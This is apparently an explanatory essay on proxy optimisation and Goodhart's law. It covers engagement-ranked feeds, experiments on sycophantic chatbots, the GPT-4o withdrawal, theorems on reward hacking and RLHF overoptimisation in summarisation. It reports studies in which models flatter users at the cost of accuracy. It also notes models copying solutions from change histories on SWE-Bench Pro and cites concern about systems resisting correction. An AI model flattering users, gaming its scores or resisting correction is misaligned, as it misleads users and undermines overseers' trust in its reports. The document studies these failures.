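A company that sees only the length of a visit can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, visits get longer until they reach 15 items, when their net value is zero. Beyond that, the considered self expects to lose by visiting and stays away. Engagement rises steadily and then collapses, much as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. This happens even though the company in the model cares only about its users' happiness, because it wrongly assumes that people want whatever they use most.

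More engagement can also be a good sign. In one case that Kleinberg and colleagues analyse, more tempting items are also more valuable, so engagement and value rise together up to a point. Their result shows that the two can diverge, but data is needed to find out how often they do. The model also assumes that users know how much they will gain from a visit on average. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, and the company would never see the sudden collapse in engagement that would warn it of the problem.

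### What Twitter users said about their timelines

In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets this ranking selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

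Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological timeline did, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more of them expressed hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Users wanted the political tweets it selected less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preference conflicted for political tweets.

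For tweets in general, however, users slightly preferred the ranking's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. The abstract says that the ranking "underperforms in satisfying users' stated preferences", but this applies only to the political tweets. Ranking by engagement seems to have served users tolerably well on most subjects but badly on politics, the subject most likely to make them angry.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who say they want less hostility may mean less hostility towards themselves. On reflection, some of them might want to hear from civil opponents,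 but few such tweets may have been available, since Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of the twenty. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Flattering answers

With chat assistants, sycophancy is the clearest example of a conflict between what users choose and what they endorse on reflection. A sycophantic assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers commonly train assistants on people's choices between pairs of replies, so if people choose flattery, training will reinforce it.

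Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user's views, using 15,000 choices between pairs of replies collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used the labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

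In a second test, people compared a persuasive reply that endorsed a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes had more to do with not knowing the facts than with wanting their own views confirmed.

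*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later analysis of three preference datasets, further narrows the criticism of users' choices. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and users who are right should prefer replies that agree with them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested by experiment whether flattery does any harm. The final version, published in *Science* (2026) under the same title, covers 2,405 participants and also compares 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than the human advisers did. In one case The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park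 without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version told to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the rest got one told to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "honest", so they may have thought they were getting the impartial advice they would want on reflection.

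The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other version's disapproval. It also doesn't show who was to blame in these quarrels, and a person who did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise. The other experiments partly address this second problem because they used invented conflicts based on real ones in which an online community had judged the person to be wrong. Participants who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages to the other person, compared with 50% for those who read a flattering reply.

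In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral chatbot and found small effects. For three weeks, people regularly discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot. People who used the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with others as before, and the flattery did not make them less humble about their own opinions. In a further experiment, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more.

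Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and pick one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate survey, people said that emotional support and validation mattered much more to them from someone close than from an AI. The two groups answered different questions, but the contrast suggests that people may choose an AI that gives them the support and validation they say they look for from people close to them.

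People like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, and they did better on questions that had a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had predicted the opposite.

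When researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter more, it influenced people less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with the finding that people like flattery, since the ordinary chatbot already flattered them, perhaps about as much as they wanted. People probably also want more reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment, because they would lose money by investing for a bad reason, whereas the friend would be the one hurt if they wrongly decided not to apologise.

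### The demand for GPT-4o's return

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI promoted GPT-5's better results on software engineering benchmarks and its lower rate of invented facts, but many users complained that it did not behave like GPT-4o. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October, Sam Altman promised a version with more of the personality people had liked, for those who wanted it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

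On one reading, these users had lost something valuable that the benchmarks did not measure. Some described specific tasks that GPT-4o did better. One user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and found that it picked up irony and subtext without prompting, whereas GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it had not. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, another user called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Such people had spent months learning how to work with one model, and a higher score on coding tasks did not replace what they had learned.

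The other reading is that users missed a trait that did not serve them. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, especially after an update in April 2025, and OpenAI listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment to AI companions supports seeing the protest as grief rather than a considered judgement of the models' abilities. Some comments do sound like grief. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described losing "a friend of my heart" and crying all morning.

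But grief is weak evidence that what someone lost was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. OpenAI's description is not decisive either, because the company had a product to defend and less emotional reliance is an improvement only if the reliance was harmful. The protest also doesn't show how many people wanted GPT-4o back, because users who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to campaign.

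Both readings are probably right about some users. The fiction writer's complaint is about quality, and comparing the two models' comments on the same stories could test it. The claim about unhealthy attachment is harder to test because it would take a trial that randomly assigned people to keep or lose the model and followed them for months. Even the user who said "I don't care if your new model is smarter" may have had a sound reason, since an unpleasant collaborator can make people work worse. A warm manner could help that user finish a novel, but it could also help them avoid making an apology.

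### Who decides what is good for users

If choices can mislead, a company might decide to give people what it thinks they would want on reflection. One objection is that this is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Users explicitly raised this objection during the GPT-4o dispute, and one compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Adults may choose comfort over improvement, and a company that has never met them is badly placed to call that choice wrong. A company could also call any taste unhealthy if it was expensive or embarrassing to serve.

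Defenders of some interference with users' choices can appeal to the users' own wishes. A host who moves a bowl of chips away because a guest asked is helping the guest keep a resolution, just as a tutoring program helps a student who asked for hints by withholding answers. But few users state such wishes, and a host who moves the chips based on a guess may annoy a hungry guest.

Every assistant has some conversational style. OpenAI chose both GPT-4o's warmth and GPT-5's reserve, so making a new assistant less flattering doesn't override a choice that users had already made. This is a better argument for a less flattering default than for removing an option that people know and use.

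The paternalism objection doesn't apply when the choice affects somebody else. The friend who never gets an apology did not agree to the flattery, so protecting that friend isn't paternalism towards the user. In other cases, users mistake flattery for objective advice, so they have not knowingly chosen flattery. Telling them what they are getting would respect their judgement more than deciding for them, though whether they would then choose differently is unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing such warnings, but expect that most of the remedy will have to come from changing the models.

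The case for interfering with users' choices therefore seems strongest for honest labels and sensible defaults, and weakest for taking a familiar tool away from adults who say it helps them. Severe harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, could justify more interference.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question an assumption behind much alignment research, that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, or the combined preferences of many users, as far as possible. They object to treating preferences as basic, because people have reasons for what they prefer and can revise a preference when those reasons turn out to be bad. They propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. By the standards of a tutor's role,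 doing a student's homework is bad tutoring even if the student is pleased, which explains what went wrong with the copied solutions without anyone having to guess what the student secretly wants.

Preferences still matter under their proposal, because someone has to find out whether students understand the hints, and students' complaints are good evidence. The proposal also moves the argument over paternalism to the people who write the standards. But a public standard lets users know in advance what an assistant will refuse to do, so they can object to it or choose another assistant.

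*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a further difficulty with appealing to reflection. Using a system can change what people want, so the system can satisfy their preferences partly by having shaped them. After three weeks with the flattering chatbot, participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. If someone asked them then which they preferred on reflection, the chatbot would have partly shaped their answer. Asking before they started would avoid that influence, but they would know less about what the chatbot was like to use.

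### When the average suits neither group

Even if every user's preferences were clear and well considered, combining them could go wrong. Suppose that half of an assistant's users want finished solutions and the other half want to learn. The company tests three kinds of reply and collects these invented star ratings:

| Reply | Users who want solutions | Users who want to learn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
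| Complete solution | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Hints only | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Half of the solution | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The half-solution has the highest average rating, so a company that can offer only one kind of reply and chooses by average will pick it. Neither group wanted it, because the first has to finish the work and the second has already seen the step it wanted to find for itself. If 70% of users wanted solutions, the complete solution would win with an average of 3.8. The learners would then get the reply they rated at one star, and the average alone would not reveal that they existed.

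In the vote among the three chatbots, most users chose the flattering one, but 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging one. A company that followed the majority would flatter everyone. Users who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so they would lose what they had valued.

Letting people choose a style would fix much of this, and it would have let people who liked GPT-4o keep using it while others moved on. It helps less when one person wants conflicting things. A student who sets the assistant to give only hints can switch it back later, and a setting that couldn't be changed would be a nuisance the night before a deadline.

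## Why optimising a proxy can miss its target

A company that knew exactly what its users wanted would still need a number to train on. Training adjusts a model many thousands of times, and each adjustment needs a score for the model's latest outputs. Nobody can ask a user to reflect for a week before every adjustment, so the company substitutes a proxy, such as a test result or a predicted star rating. The argument that this can go wrong, even with a sensible proxy, has three premises and a conclusion:

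1. Nobody can score the target directly.
2. The proxy matches the target imperfectly.
3. Optimisation seeks high proxy scores, however they arise.
4. Therefore, strong enough optimisation can stop improving the target, or even harm it.

Optimisation here means any process that favours higher scores, from picking the highest-scoring of several replies to training a model for months. It is stronger when it searches more candidates or moves further from its starting point. Optimising a proxy can fail, but how likely and how bad the failure is depend on how the proxy differs from the target.

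### How well the premises hold

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that nobody can score the target directly, and compares an AI system's objective to a contract. People who draw up a contract can't foresee every situation, and terms for the situations they do foresee may cost too much to write or enforce. Designers of AI systems have the same problem, so the paper advises them to plan for an objective that will always differ somewhat from what people want.

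Some targets can be scored directly, though. A computer can time a program or check a proof, so no proxy is needed if the user wants only speed or a valid proof. A randomised trial can even measure the benefit to users, but it takes weeks, and training needs scores in seconds. For most of what people ask of an assistant, the premise is true in a weaker form: nobody can score the target quickly and cheaply enough to train on it.

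Proxies are imperfect. Programmers' ratings of code had a correlation of only about 0.62 with unit test results, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests. But optimising an imperfect proxy causes problems only when the proxy scores a worse reply above a better one. A proxy that always equals half the target gives nearly every reply the wrong number, but optimising it works perfectly because it still puts all the replies in the right order.

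The training algorithm receives only the score, so if a correct function and a faulty one both pass every test, it reinforces both equally. However, the trained model may not be very good at getting high scores. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out that training never fully achieves its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the training data are only a sample, and training ends before it has found the best possible settings. They count this as a second source of error, in addition to the imperfect proxy. It can also protect users, because training may fail to find loopholes that would have harmed them.

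Even if all three premises are true, the target may keep improving for as long as anyone optimises the proxy. To identify the cases where it will stop improving, we need to know why the proxy diverges from the target.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that inflation is low whenever bank deposits grow slowly, so it restricts deposits. People may then move their money into accounts that don't count as deposits, leaving inflation unchanged.

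The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The principle applies readily to benchmarks. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a score increasingly measures the optimisation once developers train on a benchmark's questions, report results selectively or tune a model to its raters' tastes.

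Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted such failures into four mechanisms. In the simplest, which they call regressional, selecting for a high score also selects for good luck. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of an assistant on two hundred users each and releases the one with the highest average rating. Some versions happened to get generous users, and the winner is more likely than the others to be one of them. Its ratings will probably drop after release, although it may still be the best of the twenty.

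In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes the proxy to values so unusual that its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Among ordinary replies, those that cite three sources may be more reliable than those that cite none. A model trained to cite as many sources as possible might cite eighty, and such replies were previously so rare that nobody has checked whether they are reliable.

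The causal mechanism applies when the proxy predicts the target without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality. Padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

The adversarial mechanism requires another party with different aims. If companies buy whichever model scores highest on a public benchmark, a vendor can train its model on the benchmark's questions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The model could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak for that. Models have since copied solutions from projects' change histories when tested on SWE-Bench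 Pro. This has a similar effect, although it takes little strategy.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of these categories, objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant also acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart first discussed. The objection to the regressional category matters in practice because luck alone does much less damage than the name "Goodhart's law" suggests.

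### When the only error is luck

Let *G* be how useful a reply really is, and *M* the score that a program gives it:

$$M = G + \text{error}$$

Suppose *G* and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). An assistant writes 100 replies, and the program picks the one with the highest *M*.

Independent variances add up, so *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. To find its expected usefulness, multiply the score by the share of the variation that comes from *G*:

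$$\text{expected } G = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\text{error})} \times M = \frac{1}{2} \times 3.55 \approx 1.77$$

The other half of the score is luck. Searching through more replies increases both halves:

| Replies to choose from | Expected *M* of the winner | Expected *G* of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

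The score increasingly overstates the winner's usefulness, but that usefulness keeps rising. If the program could have picked by *G* itself, the best of 100 would have had a usefulness of 2.51, so picking by the noisy proxy still achieves 71% of the possible gain.

Someone who examines only the top scores can think the proxy is much worse than it is. Across all replies, *M* and *G* have a correlation of 0.71. Among the top 1% by score, it is only about 0.30, because those scores are close together and luck largely determines their order. As selection gets stricter, the correlation shrinks towards zero, so the measure stops being a good one, but the target keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe this outcome as benign. A benchmark could likewise separate strong models from weak ones but be little help in choosing between the top two.

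*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act in, considers regressional errors the easiest kind to deal with. Anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly, here by half. The discount prevents disappointment, though it doesn't improve the chosen reply. It can also change the choice when some scores are noisier than others, for example when one assistant has ten ratings and another has ten thousand.

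### When a few errors are enormous

The target keeps gaining in this model because very large errors almost never happen. An error above five standard deviations occurs about once in 3.5 million replies. Many quantities have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. A proxy's errors might also follow this pattern, with small errors on most replies and very large ones on a few strange replies.

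El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed the effects of such errors in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In one case, they distributed *G* evenly between 0 and 1 and added an independent error that followed a power law to get *M*. Under this law, an error twice as large is only about 5.7 times as rare, however large it already is. Most of the errors were tiny, and the overall correlation between *M* and *G* was above 0.9999. As the selection threshold rose, the average *G* of the selected candidates first increased, then dropped sharply, and eventually returned to 0.5, the average without any selection.

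Along the way, the relation between score and usefulness reversed among the top scorers. To reach a threshold *m*, a reply of usefulness *g* needs an error of at least *m* − *g*, so a bad reply needs a bigger error than a good one. Under a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. The average score of the replies that pass is

$$\text{average } M = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

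where β controls how quickly large errors become rare, and was 3.5 in this case. Suppose the threshold is 4. Perfect replies, with a *G* of 1, need an error of at least 3, and those that pass score 6 on average. Worthless replies, with a *G* of 0, need an error of at least 4, and those that pass score about 6.67. Anyone who looked only at the replies above the threshold would find that the worse ones tended to score higher.

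Selecting too hard loses the earlier gains, but selection here never does worse than picking at random. A good reply needs less luck than a bad one to pass any threshold, so it is always at least as likely to pass.

The target can end up below its starting point only if the error depends on *G*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. The average *G* then falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the errors average out to zero at every level of *G*. Something similar could happen with medical advice. Someone giving an honest answer can impress a patient only so much, because they have to admit what nobody knows, whereas someone inventing an answer can promise a quick cure. Choosing the most impressive answer would therefore mean choosing an invented one.

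Heavy tails can also help when usefulness has a heavier tail than the error. The top scores then mostly reflect usefulness, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between score and usefulness among them approaches 1. Lighter tails aren't always safer when the error depends on usefulness. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors come with low usefulness, and found that optimisation drives usefulness to its minimum, faster when the tail is lighter.

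El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, one should keep at least roughly the top half of candidates. Picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. No proxy for usefulness has a correlation near that high, so anyone who followed the rule could not choose the best of 100 replies. But the rule is for the worst case. When both usefulness and error followed power laws, and the errors were small enough for the rule to permit keeping one candidate in 256, the reversal began only at about one in four million.

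The risk in practice therefore depends on the kind of error that real proxies make, and there is little evidence on that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two reward models, which are models trained on human judgements to score outputs. The models' scores for tens of thousands of texts mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous. A search for texts with exceptionally high scores found only small gains. These results are encouraging because Kwa and colleagues also proved that optimisation can raise the target without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the target. But they think that independence fails in practice, so their proof may not apply to the reward models they examined.

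### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any luck or measurement error, because it accurately measures only part of what people want. Suppose a coding assistant has 10 units of effort to divide between *c*, making the code correct, and *r*, making it readable. The value to the user is

$$\text{value} = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{r}, \qquad c + r = 10$$

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit of effort spent on readability adds 1 to the value, and the tenth adds 0.16. The proxy is a set of unit tests that measures *c* perfectly and doesn't measure *r* at all.

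| Correctness *c* | Readability *r* | Proxy score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

As effort on correctness rises from 2 to 5 units, the score and the value rise together, so any comparison of assistants in that range would show that the higher-scoring one is more useful. Beyond 5, each unit of effort moved from readability to correctness loses more value than it adds. At 10, the assistant has the highest possible test score but is worth less than it was at the start. Better tests of correctness would not help, because the existing tests already measure correctness accurately.

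Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the system's objective counts only some of them, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. They showed that, under two conditions, optimising any such objective for long enough pushes the value to people below any given level.

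One condition is that every extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the possible states worth at least a given amount must form a compact set, which implies that every attribute is bounded within that set. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because gains in one attribute eventually can't make up for losses in another. Without this condition, optimising the test score might do no harm. For example, if the value in the toy case were *c* + *r*, it would be 10 however the assistant divided its effort.

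The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the toy case, readability cannot fall below zero, so the value can never drop below 3.16. Unreadable code does limited harm, but if the tests also ignored whether the code leaks customers' passwords, the losses could exceed anything the code was worth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, which are easier to measure. In the calculation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the decline.

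This example uses an invented formula, and the theorem describes a system that optimises one fixed objective to the end. Real training stops earlier, and companies revise their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the objective along the way, or preventing changes to the omitted attributes, can avoid the loss. The trade-off may also take a while to appear, because an assistant that wastes half its effort can become both more correct and more readable until it has no wasted effort left to redirect.

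### Proxies that can never go wrong

Even a flawed proxy would be safe if raising it could never lower the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if one way of behaving can score higher on it than another but be worse for the target.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which its owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. This makes the proxy hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom sometimes gives equal scores to robots that the owner values differently, but it never scores the worse one higher.

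That proxy is safe only if the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. It cleans 1.5 rooms on average but scores only 0.5, because the kitchen doesn't count. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1, so the less useful robot gets the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that optimising essentially any proxy can miss its target. If a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy that never rises while the target falls must either rank all behaviours exactly as the target does or give them all the same score, which makes it useless.

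A simplified version of the proof starts with a proxy and a target that agree on the best and worst behaviour. Suppose a third behaviour is 40% of the way from worst to best on the target but 70% of the way on the proxy. A system that does the best thing 55% of the time and the worst thing otherwise averages 55% on both measures, so it beats the third behaviour on the target but loses to it on the proxy. Such disagreements are impossible only if the two percentages are equal for every behaviour, in which case the proxy ranks everything as the target does. The theorem covers only systems that act at random, which includes language models because they normally choose their words partly at random.

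The theorem establishes that the proxy ranks some worse behaviour above a better one, but not that training will lead from the better one to the worse one, or that the difference between them is large. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs of behaviours that don't matter in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on a proxy that counts clean dishes, but a robot won't discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

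The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only finitely many behaviours to choose from. Skalse and colleagues showed that in this case there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the target, provided that at least two of the behaviours really differ. A company deciding which of five finished assistants to release is in this position, although it would still have to find such a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two options, a trained model and a reference model. The proxy is then hackable only if it ranks the worse model higher, and whether it does so is close to what a company wants to know before a release.

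### Whether a correlated proxy is good enough

Most people who use a proxy know that it is imperfect, but would say that it only needs to correlate with the target. This is true in the bell-curve model, where any positive correlation means that the target's average value rises with the proxy score, without limit.

Mild optimisation, such as a company choosing between a few finished models or an assistant submitting the best of five drafts, selects from the same kind of output on which the correlation was measured. A correlated proxy is then usually good enough, provided that it covers everything important that varies between the options and does not overrate bad outputs more than others.

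A correlation between a proxy and its target may not hold once a model is trained to maximise the proxy, because training changes which outputs the model produces. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the target is a short total commute and the proxy is the average speed of the cars. When the cars drove much as people do, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. After an algorithm trained some of the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a pandemic and of blood sugar control, and in the training of a language model.

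A large sample may not reveal the problem in advance. Suppose one reply in 100,000 flatters the user so heavily that it gets top marks despite being wrong. A company that checks its proxy on 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and the proxy's correlation with usefulness will look excellent. If training then reinforces that style, the rare reply can become the usual one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were scarce in the data used to build the evaluator, and superficial features then dominate the score.

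Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why optimising a proxy often improves the target at first and then makes it worse. The process is like crossing a fenced field where going north improves the target and going north-east improves the proxy. A walker heading north-east also moves north until they reach the fence, which represents the limits of what the system can do. They can then improve the proxy only by following the fence. If that takes them east and slightly south, every further step makes the target worse. This is less likely when the angle between the target and proxy directions is smaller, so a closer proxy is safer.

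Karwowski and colleagues also tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated targets and proxies. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the proxies, and we can't use it to estimate how often an AI assistant's training will go wrong. But the experiments show that the decline is neither rare nor inevitable, at least in simple settings.

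A proxy that correlates better with people's ratings isn't always safer to train on. The combined score that Dibia and colleagues devised for evaluating models tracks programmers' ratings better than unit tests do, because it gives partial credit to code that nearly works. Training a model on that score could easily backfire, because such code already gets almost full marks and fixing the last bug adds very little. Unit tests give the same code zero, so training on them strongly rewards fixing the bug.

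A company that trains on a correlated proxy can keep checking the correlation during training. This is a good approach wherever someone can measure the target occasionally, even if too rarely to train on it. The company can also limit how far training moves the model. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a suitable penalty for departing from the starting behaviour guarantees some improvement in the target, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty.

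Maier and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that strong optimisation plausibly harms the target by default, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a firm limit on how far they optimise. The first claim seems right for most proxies. The second is less well supported, because the theorems show what some kinds of error would do but not which kind real systems have. They are mainly concerned about a system that resists correction once it has gone wrong, because developers who found the breaking point by passing it would then be too late. If the worst result is a less useful assistant, a company can go back to an earlier version, provided it notices the decline by measuring something other than the proxy.

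## What happened when models were optimised on proxies

Researchers and companies have optimised hard for proxies in at least four settings: summaries, reward models, a public leaderboard and ChatGPT. Each time, someone found a gap between the proxy and the target by checking the target in another way. The gaps had different causes, and only some were due to overoptimisation, in which the target improves at first and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

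### Summaries that match a reference

ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person. Researchers have used it to evaluate and train models. An example in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shows its weakness. A young man on Reddit says he is going to the beach for his first date and asks for tips. The human-written summary has 21 words. A copy that changed "beach" to "office" would share 20 of them, but an accurate summary by one of the paper's models shares only 11.

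Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI wanted short summaries that would tell people what a post said without their having to read it. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which one these labellers would choose. They then used reinforcement learning to make another model more likely to write the kinds of summaries that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred this model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate references.

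To compare the two proxies, the researchers generated many summaries of each post and picked the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward-model score. As they chose from more summaries, the quality of those picked by ROUGE score peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than the quality of those picked by reward-model score.

ROUGE was a weak proxy even before anyone optimised it. When labellers compared two summaries by the imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For the better summaries by the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

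Scores based on wording can still rise when a model gets no better at its task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had mimicked the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Pushing the better proxy too far

The reward model also failed when Stiennon and colleagues optimised it hard enough. They controlled how hard by subtracting a penalty from each summary's score:

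$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{summary})}{\pi_{0}(\text{summary})}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training would write this summary, and π₀ is that probability before training. A summary that has become much more likely gets a large penalty. A higher β increases the penalty, which limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour to raise its score.

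The researchers trained models with different strengths of optimisation, set by β, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but labellers liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

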